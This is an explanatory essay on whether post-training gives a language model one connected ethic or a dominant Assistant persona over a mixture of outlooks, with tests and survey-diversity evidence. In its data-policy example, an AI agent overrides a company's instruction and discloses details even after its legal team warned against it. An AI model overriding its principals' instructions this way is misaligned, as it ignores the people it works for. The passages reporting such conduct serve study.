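# Does post-training give a language model one ethic, or one dominant persona over many?

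## What is a base model, and what does post-training change?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. To build a chatbot, companies such as OpenAI and Google first train the network to predict an enormous body of writing by many people who disagree about right and wrong. This produces a base model. Then, in post-training, they train it on far less material to answer users as a single assistant. The assistant tends to give a narrower range of opinions than the base model, and *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) cites several earlier studies that found this. It is less clear whether post-training leaves the model with one moral outlook, or with one habitual character and the ability to express other outlooks.

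### The base model

The first phase of training produces a base model. In this phase, the network repeatedly reads part of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets slightly more probability. The Allen Institute for AI has published every stage of the training process for its Olmo 3 models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports training on as many as 5.9 trillion tokens in this phase.

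Training a model to predict text rewards good guesses about who is writing, but does not favour wise opinions over foolish ones. For example, the invented openings "After thirty years as a hospice chaplain, I believe that helping a patient to die is" and "After watching my mother beg for eleven weeks, I believe that helping a patient to die is" end in the same nine words, but a reader would expect them to continue differently, and so will a model that predicts well. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argued that language models in general can infer properties of the likely writer from the text so far, including beliefs and goals, and that these inferences shape what they write next. He based this argument on a survey of earlier experiments, on models he described as error-prone.

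With only the nine words both openings share, the model has almost no evidence about the author, and its probabilities spread over the many sorts of people who write sentences like that. In this sense, a base model holds a mixture of moral outlooks, each with a probability that shifts with the context.

Base models from 2025 have already been trained on a good deal of text in an assistant's style. After the main training run for Olmo 3, for example, Ettinger and colleagues trained the model on a further 100 billion tokens, deliberately including instructions and worked reasoning to prepare it for post-training. Comparing such a base model with the finished assistant may therefore miss part of the change.

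### From base model to assistant

A base model makes a poor assistant because it continues a request when the user wants it carried out. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, gave GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of the time, a request in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, which is a sensible guess at what follows such a line on a page of writing exercises. InstructGPT, the version with further training, wrote the story. (The researchers picked the prompt to make the point, though they did not pick among the outputs.)

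Post-training is all the later training that makes this difference. For the largest InstructGPT model, it took under 2 percent of the computation used to train GPT-3. Post-training has several stages, which developers combine in different ways.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. The model still learns to predict the next token, but each text is now a request followed by an example of the answer the developers want. Asked for a story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach, a contractor writes one, and training makes the model more likely to respond with the contractor's words. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts at this stage. Today, other language models often write the example answers. The version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before answering learned from over two million examples, nearly all written by models such as DeepSeek R1. Ettinger and colleagues filtered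 out incomplete and repetitive answers, as well as reasoning that reflected Chinese political values, so a stage that was mostly about skills also involved a judgment about values.

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one, and the next stage relies on this. Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. They then trained a second network, the reward model, to give any answer a single score that is higher the more the contractors would like it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

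Instructions to the contractors may become traits of the model. OpenAI told them to reward epistemic humility. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict the result, then listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instruction caused this hedging, but they did not test this. A model could also come to hedge on moral questions in this way.

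The reward model gives each answer a single score, which doesn't show how much the contractors disagreed. Any two of them agreed on which answer was better about 73 percent of the time, and OpenAI asked only one contractor about most comparisons. Optimizing against the score can turn a slight majority preference among contractors into a strong preference in the trained model.

The KL penalty limits this by penalizing the model for moving its answer probabilities away from their values at the start of the stage. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it was trained on, and without the penalty the language model can lose variety and collapse onto one high-scoring answer.

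Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in the same work, does away with the separate reward model. It trains on prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and directly raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The pull towards the starting point is built into the algorithm. For example, the prompt might be "My brother wants to borrow money again, should I lend it?", with a preferred answer that asks what happened last time and a rejected one that lectures about thrift. After training on enough such pairs, the model asks more questions and lectures less.

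The pairs used in preference training need not record anybody's preference. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues built 200,000 pairs by taking the preferred answer from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model of the same family. They wanted a contrast in skill, but the pairs also included any moral leanings in the larger model's answers.

The most recent addition is reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. It commonly uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of answers to one question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. For example, if the model makes eight attempts at an algebra problem and two are right, a checker gives each right answer 1 and each wrong answer 0, so the average is 0.25. Training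 then makes the two right attempts more likely and the other six less likely. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, all the scores equal the average and the group provides no training signal, so Ettinger and colleagues drop such groups.

GRPO doesn't require a checker. DeepSeek's researchers, for example, drew 64 answers per question and had a reward model score them. A checker can't settle questions such as whether to lend money to a brother. About a fifth of the prompts in this stage of Olmo 3's reasoning version are general chat, and another language model scores those answers from 0 to 1. Ettinger and colleagues also left out the KL penalty at this stage. They describe this as common practice and report that it caused neither unstable training nor over-optimization. Those results don't show what happened to the variety of answers, which the penalty was also meant to protect.

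### Reading off a model's opinions

A model samples each answer from the probabilities it computes, so the same question can get different answers. Researchers who want to know a model's view on a question therefore ask it many times and sort the answers by position. The shares of answers taking each position make up the model's stance distribution on that question.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this in *Value Drifts* for 550 questions in eleven topics, among them "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" They sampled five answers to each question and had another model, GPT-4o, judge whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. They averaged these judgments over the answers to each question and over the fifty questions in each topic. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 by hand and agreed with GPT-4o's judgments in 92 percent of cases.

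The averaging matters because a single answer carries little information. If one model supports a policy in every answer and another supports it in nine answers out of ten, they will usually look identical when asked once. Five answers from the second model will all be supportive about 59 percent of the time, but the 250 answers in a topic would almost certainly include the minority view.

Bhatia and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the likeliest tokens, and any value below 1 makes answers less varied than the model's own probabilities would, so a stance distribution is most informative when compared with others measured the same way. The researchers also added the word "Response:" to the prompt for base models, which may not treat a bare question as something to answer. By the reasoning about implied authors above, even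 that small cue is evidence about what kind of text the model is continuing, so a base model's opinions always depend on some such framing.

### Three things pluralism could mean

Post-training is meant to narrow a model's answers to some extent. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should have information about the misconception, but it shouldn't assert it in half of its answers on the topic. This argument is strong for matters of fact but much weaker for a question like whether eating meat is wrong, where half the population may hold a view that others can't show them is mistaken. For such questions, we need to define a good spread of answers, and *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three possibilities.

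A model is Overton-pluralistic if its response covers all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Asked about eating meat, such a model would give the arguments from animal suffering, custom, diet and livelihood in one reply. Someone has to decide which answers count as reasonable, and deciding badly gives false balance.

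Steerable pluralism is a model's ability to represent a requested view faithfully. If asked to reply as a devout Jain would, the model uses Jain premises to argue against slaughtering animals, and if asked for a cattle farmer's view, it gives one that a cattle farmer would recognize. The developer must choose which perspectives to allow, and the model may produce a caricature when the label is as broad as a nationality.

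A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a reference population does. If three in ten people in a country think that eating meat is wrong, about three in ten of the model's sampled answers say so. This suits a researcher who wants to test a survey on simulated respondents. It suits a public chatbot less well, because the model would also repeat harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and because it is hard to say which population a worldwide product should match. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps all three kinds of pluralism and holds that any claim of pluralism has to name the people whose judgments define success, whether a whole population, a region or a subgroup.

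A model can do well on one of the three and badly on another. If it always gave a perfect Overton answer, its stance distribution would be entirely on "neutral", which is as narrow as possible. It would fail the distributional test but might still do very well when asked to argue one side. A narrow stance distribution is therefore weak evidence about what else a model can express.

Dierking and colleagues make a similar distinction between what a model does by default and what it can do on request. Their example is an assistant that recommends recipes with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan, then switches to vegan ones. They use "default collapse" to mean that a model's answers concentrate on one perspective when the prompt calls for none in particular, and "steerability loss" to mean that the model becomes less able to take up another perspective when told to. A model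 can show either without the other.

The same narrow answers could therefore have two different sources. Post-training might have built one ethic, a connected set of moral dispositions that governs whatever the model does. Or it might have made one character the default and left the rest of the mixture in place, perhaps because the assistant is itself a simulated author of the kind a base model can produce. The two would look the same in ordinary conversation, but they should differ when a user asks for another view, when the prompt stops looking like a chat, or when someone trains the model a little further on unrelated material. One ethic ought to carry over into those settings, whereas a default character could give way to the other outlooks.

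## What would distinguish a unified ethic from a dominant persona?

There are two possibilities besides one ethic or one default character over many outlooks. Post-training may have damaged those other outlooks, or the model's uniform answers may not come from any connected set of values.

### Four hypotheses

If a model has a unified ethic, the moral dispositions that govern its conduct are connected, so the same considerations produce many of its verdicts. A model that objects to hiding a diagnosis because this takes a choice away from the patient should object to hiding a fee from a borrower for the same reason. A unified ethic can still weigh several values, and a model that has one can explain ethics it rejects, as a Catholic theologian can lecture on utilitarianism.

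If post-training leaves the mixture of personas intact and makes one dominant, the dispositions belong to the Assistant, the character it has made by far the most likely speaker in a chat. The other outlooks would return in full when the context made a different speaker more likely.

A model with a dominant persona over a damaged mixture behaves the same in ordinary chats, but training has also weakened its other outlooks. When asked to speak as a strict Kantian, it gives a caricature, or the Assistant's own opinion in Kantian vocabulary.

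Finally, the model may have no ethic, only answers that training has attached to familiar kinds of questions, with no principle linking them. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, raise a version of this possibility to explain why models' moral verdicts change with the wording of a question. They consider their data compatible both with error around an underlying policy and with there being no such policy.

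These are pure cases, and a real model could have a connected ethic about honesty and only stock answers about animals.

Narrow default answers fit all four. If several characters might be speaking, the probability that the model answers "permissible" is an average over them:

P(permissible) = sum over characters c of P(c) × P(permissible | c)

Suppose a base model answers from a permissive outlook 60 percent of the time and a dissenting outlook 40 percent of the time. The permissive outlook always answers "permissible" and the dissenting one never does, so the model answers "permissible" 60 percent of the time. Post-training could raise this to 95 percent by making the model use the permissive outlook 95 percent of the time, which would leave the dissenting outlook intact but rarely used. It could also keep the 60–40 split and teach the dissenting outlook to answer "permissible" seven times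 in eight (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.875 = 0.95), which would mostly destroy that outlook. A single ethic that nearly always favours the act would also give 95 percent, as would a habit of answering "permissible" to a certain phrase. More samples of the default answer would measure the 95 percent more precisely but wouldn't show which of these produced it.

### Six tests

Researchers can separate the hypotheses by changing the conditions in which the model answers, or by looking inside it.

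| Test | Unified ethic | Persona, intact mixture | Persona, damaged mixture | No ethic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach: other views come out on request | Faithful account or open refusal | Faithful account | Caricature, or the Assistant's own view | Depends on the wording of the request |
| Reversal: a little training brings them back | Other views stay away | Whole outlooks return quickly | Outlooks return slowly or in part | Trained answers flip and the rest stay put |
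| Consistency: judgments agree across wording, format and topic | Agreement everywhere | Agreement while the Assistant is speaking | Agreement while the Assistant is speaking | Verdicts change with trivial rewording |
| Linked generalization: training one trait moves others | Traits that share a principle move together | Traits that go together in a character move together | The same, towards fewer characters | Little moves beyond the trained answers |
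| Location: the Assistant lies among other characters and can drift | Moral dispositions hold even when the character drifts | Verdicts drift with the character | Verdicts drift, with fewer distinct characters nearby | The Assistant's place has little to do with its verdicts |
| Retention: the base model's moral representations survive | They survive, perhaps reorganized | They survive | They are partly missing | They may survive without driving the answers |

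To test reach, a researcher asks for a view that the model no longer gives by default and checks whether someone who holds that view would accept the result. A failure can have two causes, which Dierking and colleagues separate with an extra prompt. They describe a value, show the model two answers and ask which one expresses it. A model that picks the right answer but won't give it when told to follow the value is declining, which a firm unified ethic could explain. A model that picks the wrong answer can no longer recognize the view, which suggests damage. Success is harder to interpret, because an intact mixture and a well-informed unified ethic both predict it.

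Reversal means training the model a little further and measuring how quickly the other outlooks return, compared with how quickly a model that never had those outlooks learns them. If the post-trained model is much faster, the extra training probably uncovered something that was still there. The breadth of the return matters too. If training on a few arguments against eating veal also makes the model argue just as well against leather and zoos, a whole outlook has come back. If only its answers about veal change, training may have replaced one habit with another.

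Consistency is the main test for whether there is an ethic at all. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' responses to moral dilemmas were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". No ethic gives a reason for that. A model that always returned the same verdict would be perfectly stable, though, so stability can't be the only requirement. Libert and colleagues set four conditions for a coherent policy:

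- The verdict doesn't change under paraphrase.
- As one morally relevant quantity grows, such as the harm from a chemical spill, the verdict moves in one direction or stays where it is.
- The verdict isn't close to a coin flip.
- The model doesn't choose an option when everyone affected prefers another and the relevant authorities permit it.

Only the last condition involves a moral position, and a modest one. In one scenario, a customer wanted details of a financial company's data policy, but the company had told its AI agent to send customers a link. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed the details almost every time, while Kimi K2.6 followed the company's instruction 85 to 90 percent of the time. These two models had the highest scores.

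A single ethic and a mixture should also leave different patterns when a model has to rank values. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) had five models choose the worse of two moral violations, over many pairs. They checked whether the choices fitted one ranking followed with some error, or a set of rankings from which the model draws. For example, a model might have three characters that each make a third of its choices. One ranks harm worst, then disloyalty, then desecration. Another ranks disloyalty worst, then desecration, then harm, and the last ranks desecration worst, then harm, then disloyalty. Together they judge harm worse than disloyalty in two-thirds of choices, disloyalty worse than desecration in two-thirds, and desecration worse than harm in two-thirds, so the totals form a circle even though each character is consistent.

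A model's majority choices can fit a single ranking even when no mixture of rankings could produce its choice frequencies. Suppose a model puts harm above disloyalty 90 percent of the time, disloyalty above desecration 90 percent of the time, and harm above desecration 60 percent of the time. The majority choices fit one ranking, with harm first and desecration last. But if the model drew a ranking from a mixture for each choice, at least 80 percent of the draws would have to satisfy both of the 90 percent preferences. All of those rankings put harm above desecration, so the model would do so at least 80 percent of the time, not 60.

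Averaging can hide inconsistency in a model's choices. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over question sets and presentation orders, most models appeared to have an orderly ranking, but that ranking did not match any of the separate sets. A researcher who pools answers before checking their consistency may therefore find an ethic that the averaging created.

Linked generalization occurs when training on one trait changes others. It counts against the hypothesis of no ethic, but both a unified ethic and a persona predict it, so distinguishing them depends on which traits change together. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) predicts that training on an answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. In one of its examples, a model learns to use archaic bird names and then states that the United States has 38 states,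 as if it were living in the nineteenth century. A character from that period would do both, though no principle connects them. A moral version might be a model that learns to disclose hidden fees. If it also starts to admit its own errors, either hypothesis could explain the change, but if it also becomes prim about swearing, the explanation is probably a persona.

The other tests look at the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text. Researchers can find a persona direction, along which a character or trait becomes stronger or weaker, and steer the model by pushing its activations along that direction. Lu and colleagues did this in *The Assistant Axis* (2026) with Gemma 2 27B, a model from Google. When told to act as a judge, the model normally introduced itself as an AI emulating one. Steered away from the Assistant, it answered, "I am the gavel, the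 scale of justice held aloft". This change of character reveals little about the model's moral views. To test those, a researcher would give the model the same moral dilemmas before and after steering. If its verdicts stay the same while its character changes, they don't depend on the Assistant.

Retention is the extent to which post-training preserves what the base model had learned about morality. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) looked for it by computing directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity in seven base models and their post-trained counterparts. A surviving direction is weaker evidence than a surviving outlook, because a model may still represent loyalty well but no longer be able to argue as someone who puts loyalty first. A model with a unified ethic would also need to represent the values it weighs, so retention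 mostly helps to tell an intact mixture from a damaged one.

### Three invented models

This made-up example shows how the tests work together. A man has an inherited heart condition and forbids his doctor to tell his sister, who may have it too. The doctor tells her anyway. Three models, A, B and C, each judge the doctor's disclosure permissible in 95 of 100 samples. A researcher then asks each model to answer as a physician who believes that confidentiality has no exceptions, and separately asks the original question in five other wordings that keep every fact. The figures are numbers of "permissible" answers out of 100.

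| Invented model | Default | Speaking as the strict physician | Lowest and highest of five rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 3 | 92 and 97 |
| B | 95 | 88 | 93 and 98 |
| C | 95 | 41 | 18 and 96 |

Model C has no ethic on this question. Its 95 came from one way of putting the case, and another way brings the figure down to 18. Its 41 as the strict physician means little, since a different wording of that request would probably give another number. (A range like C's is realistic. Libert and colleagues measured differences of up to 99 percentage points between paraphrases of the same scenario.)

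Model B is stable, but when it plays a physician who believes in strict confidentiality, it approves of breaking confidentiality 88 times in 100, which nobody with that belief would do. The researcher can show B two answers and ask which one the strict physician would give. If B chooses wrongly about half the time, its grasp of the physician's outlook is damaged. If B chooses correctly but explains that it won't argue for withholding the information from the sister, it may have a firm ethic of its own.

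Model A could have a persona over an intact mixture, or a unified ethic and skill at advocacy. To tell these apart, a researcher has to displace the Assistant persona. She might briefly train A on text without moral content, such as terse weather reports, and then ask the original question again. Suppose the base model behind A answered "permissible" 60 percent of the time. If A falls back to about 60 percent, its 95 percent rate came from the Assistant persona. If A stays near 95 percent both after this training and after steering away from the Assistant, its disposition doesn't depend on that persona, and a unified ethic becomes the better explanation.

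### What an ethic needs besides stable answers

If the question also says that the sister has already had a genetic test and doesn't carry the condition, the doctor no longer has a reason to tell her. If model A still answers "permissible" 95 times in 100, its verdict was stable but never depended on her risk.

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), by Haas, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities, focuses on this problem. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of co-author Joshua May's university, the paper distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated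 a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language from the use of it on a particular occasion.

According to UAB Reporter, the *Nature* paper identifies several obstacles to testing for competence. Models have been trained on the standard dilemmas and the commentary on them, so evaluators need new cases that a model can't pass by guessing the expected answer. Models can also give opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended formats. And moral judgments depend on many features at once, only some of which matter. A lie to a spouse is more acceptable if it protects a surprise party, but the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues want evaluators to vary both relevant and irrelevant features in each question and see which ones change the answer.

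In some transcripts of the data-policy scenario above, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed stability without competence. It was so committed to openness that it missed the reasons to set that commitment aside. It insisted on disclosing specific details after the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online instead.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It compares human-written rubrics for analysing moral cases with rubrics written by frontier models, and finds that the models' rubrics include 83 to 89 percent of the considerations in the human ones. This is good evidence that models can identify what matters in a case, but weaker evidence that those considerations determine their verdicts, because a model could list the sister's risk in a rubric and then ignore it when judging the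 case.

Definitions of moral competence also vary. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which doesn't explicitly require acting because of them. On the definition in *Nature*, competence rules out the hypothesis that a model has no ethic, but it doesn't favour a unified ethic over a persona, since a character can respond to reasons too. Competence may not favour unity either. Wasson and colleagues note that Haas's group wants models with many users to accommodate several sets of moral commitments in parallel, and a model that did this well would be competent but would fail a test for a single ranking.

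### Two difficulties

People who play roles can still have values of their own. An actor can play a poisoner every night without ever poisoning anyone, and a novelist with firm convictions can write dialogue for villains. Marks and colleagues make a similar point about learning. Praising a child for bullying teaches the child to bully, while praising a child for playing a bully in a school play teaches the child to act. So model A's success as the strict physician is little evidence against a unified ethic, as is the variety of opinions a model expresses when it continues a forum thread.

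A model's response to a real need during role play may not distinguish an ethic from a dominant persona. Suppose the user breaks into the scene, writes that she is the actual sister, and asks whether she should see a cardiologist. A model with an ethic would drop the role and help her, but so would a dominant Assistant that was only acting the physician. One persona can play another, so the Assistant may remain in charge throughout the role play. Reversal and location address this difficulty more directly, because unrelated training and steering can displace the Assistant itself.

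The other difficulty is that, for a language model, having an ethic may amount to no more than having a stable persona. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) proposes describing a chatbot as playing a character, so that we can use words such as "believes" without ascribing to the model human characteristics that it lacks. "The Assistant values honesty" would then be true in roughly the way that "Hamlet hesitates" is true. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends a stronger view, realism about characters, on which the character in a conversation is an entity that we can understand as having beliefs and desires that persist throughout the conversation. This view is neutral on whether characters are conscious. If realism is right, a persona with connected moral dispositions has an ethic, and asking whether the ethic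 "really" belongs to the model adds little.

Shanahan gives a reason for doubt in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), which is that a model keeps a range of possible characters open instead of settling on one well-defined character at the start of a dialogue. He allows that a longer lifetime and a persistent memory could narrow the gap between role play and the real thing. One might also reserve moral competence for agents with motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* concludes that current models lack it in that sense. None of the six tests could detect concern, and all four hypotheses are only about dispositions.

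Within that limit, consistency and linked generalization bear on whether the Assistant has an ethic, while reversal and location bear on how firmly the Assistant persona stays dominant. Injury or years of pressure can change a person's values too, and we don't conclude that the person never had any. What matters is how little training it takes to change the Assistant's values. If training the model on a few hundred billing records can remove the Assistant's scruples about confidentiality, a hospital shouldn't rely on them as the model's ethic.

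## How much does post-training narrow the answers to contested questions?

When researchers give the same survey questions to a base model and to the assistant built from it, the assistant's answers vary about half as much. Some of the lost variety probably didn't reflect different views, because a base model may also give varied answers when it fails to recognize the prompt as a survey.

Companies seldom release the base versions of their leading models, so direct comparisons mostly use open models from 2023 and 2024. Many of these have 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards.

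### Two measures on one small example

Suppose a survey asks whether divorce is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. In some country, 50 percent of people choose the first answer, 30 percent the second and 20 percent the third. A base model gives the three answers 40, 35 and 25 percent of the time, and its post-trained version gives them 95, 3 and 2 percent of the time. (All these shares are invented.)

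Entropy measures how spread out a set of shares is. It is the sum, over all answers, of each answer's share times the base-2 logarithm of one divided by that share. The country's entropy is 0.500 + 0.521 + 0.464 = 1.485. The base model's is 1.56, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three answers, and the post-trained model's is 0.33.

Entropy ignores which answer is the popular one. A model that called divorce unacceptable 95 percent of the time could also score 0.33. To compare a model with a population, researchers often use the Jensen-Shannon distance, which takes three steps:

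1. Find the midpoint between the two sets of shares. For the country and the post-trained model, it is 72.5, 16.5 and 11 percent.
2. Measure how far each set lies from the midpoint. For the country, this is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.725) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.165) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.11) = 0.163. The same sum for the model gives 0.247.
3. Average the two results and take the square root, which gives 0.45.

The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The base model's distance from the country is only 0.09.

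A third model that can't read the question and picks each of the three answers a third of the time would have the maximum entropy and a distance of 0.16 from the country. By this measure it represents the country far better than the post-trained model does, although the post-trained model favours the country's most popular answer. A model can therefore come close to a divided population without having any opinions.

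### Base models and assistants on the same surveys

Sorensen and colleagues made this comparison in 2024 with 741 questions from international opinion surveys that both Americans and Japanese had answered. The researchers measured the probability each model gave to each answer letter, so sampling temperature played no part. Because a base model may not reply with a letter, they first showed the models three sample questions with answers filled in. They repeated this five times with different sample answers and averaged the results.

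The table gives their results for five pairs of models. The last column comes from a control in which they shuffled the labels on each model's answer shares, which keeps the entropy the same but breaks the link between the shares and what the options mean. Only comparisons between the entropy figures matter, since the unit depends on the logarithm used.

| Base model → post-trained model | Entropy | Distance from US answers | Distance after shuffling |
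|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA → Tulu | 1.38 → 0.67 | 0.38 → 0.52 | 0.45 → 0.62 |
| LLaMA 2 7B → chat version | 1.20 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.51 → 0.66 |
| LLaMA 2 13B → chat version | 1.19 → 0.51 | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.51 → 0.67 |
| Gemma 7B → instruct version | 1.40 → 0.81 | 0.36 → 0.52 | 0.45 → 0.61 |
| GPT-3 → GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.24 → 0.76 | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.59 |

Every post-trained model had lower entropy than its base model, and its answers were further from the American, Japanese and German answers. On a personality questionnaire of 120 statements, four of the five pairs of base and post-trained models showed the same pattern, and GPT-3 was the exception. Sorensen and colleagues advise caution about the GPT-3 pair because OpenAI doesn't disclose enough to confirm that one model is the base of the other.

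Shuffling the labels increased the distance from American answers by 0.07 to 0.14 for the base models and by 0.09 to 0.17 for the post-trained ones. Both kinds of model therefore seem to have responded to some extent to the content of the options, and post-training didn't reduce this. On this evidence, the post-trained models moved away from American answers mainly because they put a lot of weight on one answer.

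### How much of the lost spread was noise?

The Americans' answers had an average entropy of 0.99. All five base models in the table were above that, and all five post-trained models were below it. LLaMA 2 13B fell from 1.19 to 0.51, a drop of 0.68, but the base model had started 0.20 above the Americans. In the other pairs, this excess was equal to as much as about 70 percent of the drop, with Gemma highest. This is a rough guide, since post-training may not have removed the excess first, but it suggests that saying post-training removes "half the spread" overstates the loss of human variety.

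The excess could come from a preference for certain letters or positions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested 43 models on 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The models strongly tended to choose whichever answer was labeled A. How spread out a base model's answers were also hardly depended on the question. Americans split almost evenly when asked their sex, and nearly all answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year, but the base models' answers were about equally spread on both questions.

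To correct for this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked each question with the options in many different orders and averaged how often the model chose each answer, whichever letter it had. A model that picks letter A 90 percent of the time, for example, answers "yes" 90 percent of the time when "yes" comes first and 10 percent when it comes second, which averages to 50 percent. After this correction, the base models' answers were close to uniformly random, regardless of model size or question. Very little of the spread in their answers to these questions could therefore have been a mixture of views.

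The same correction makes the post-trained results harder to interpret. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models preferred the letter A about as strongly as base models did. In the example above, a model with no view on the question has an entropy of 0.47 in either order and 1 after averaging, so low entropy can come from a strong preference for a letter. Sorensen and colleagues describe varying the sample answers but not the order of the options, so letter preference may account for some of the concentration they measured in the assistants. After the correction, the entropy of the instruction-tuned models' answers did vary more from question to question, which suggests that the models had begun to respond to the content, but their answers remained more spread out than the census answers.

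Census questions are a hard test because a model has no sex or health insurance, and an even split may be a reasonable response to a question about an unspecified person. Opinion surveys avoid that problem, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that on these, too, models appeared closest to whichever groups had the most evenly divided answers. Order effects also occur outside the census questions. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), changing the order of the response options shifted Llama 2 7B's answers by about 25 points and the 13B version's by about 46.

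When a question has a checkable answer, researchers can treat wrong answers as noise, discard them, and measure how much variety is left. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) did this with the Olmo 3 models in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* and found that wrong answers made up about 62 percent of the variety lost on one programming benchmark and about 17 percent on a test of following instructions. Researchers can't do this for contested topics such as divorce, where there is no agreed answer to check against. On contested topics, some of the post-trained models still contradicted themselves from one sample to the next, and the researchers couldn't tell whether this came from several stances or from incoherence.

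### A measure that tries to separate people from noise

One way to tell random answers from settled differences of opinion is to ask the same simulated person twice. If the model answers at random, one person's two answers will differ as much as answers from two different people. If it represents people with different but settled views, each person's answers will be more consistent with each other than with other people's.

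Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, asked each simulated person twice which colour they associate with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation". Their score is roughly the gap between how much one person's two answers differ and how much different people's answers differ. Human participants scored 15.82, and no model scored close to that.

One study compared five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, where one model in each pair had been trained with preference optimization. This training lowered the score by about 0.5 across the pairs. The effect was statistically clear but tiny compared with the gap between any of the models and people.

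In their second experiment, Murthy and colleagues asked people and models questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. They then used a clustering method to estimate the probability that a population held more than one concept of a finch. For people, this probability averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for American politicians, on whom people differ more. Preference optimization lowered the models' probabilities by about 0.08, a larger effect relative to the human figures than in the colour experiment. The models' probabilities were also no higher for politicians than for animals. Murthy and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the models more heavily on political topics, but they didn't test this.

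This evidence covers only one part of post-training. In four of the five pairs, the model without preference optimization had already been through instruction tuning or similar training. The only true base model, Llama 2, gave so many invalid answers that Murthy and colleagues left it out of both experiments. They therefore couldn't make the comparison most relevant to a base model's mixture of outlooks.

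Noise can also raise the score. Murthy and colleagues tried to make the simulated people differ by giving each a short description with a race, gender, home town, age and job. They also tried starting the prompt with a random Wikipedia sentence, or one with its words scrambled. This irrelevant text increased diversity more than the descriptions did. Each simulated person had the same scrambled sentence for both answers, so the sentence's effect counted as a stable difference between people.

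### Do free answers converge too?

Multiple-choice questions leave little room for unexpected answers, so Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, such as requests for slogans or stories. They took 100 of these requests and drew 50 answers to each from 25 language models. They then converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and calculated the similarity of every pair on a scale where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction.

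A model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of model-request pairs. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family wrote identical mottos for a social media page about wealth and success.

The results of Jiang and colleagues are much stronger evidence that assistants answer alike than that post-training made them do so. In their main results, they did not compare base models with their post-trained versions, and they leave open whether the similarity comes from the original training text, from post-training or from models learning from one another's output.

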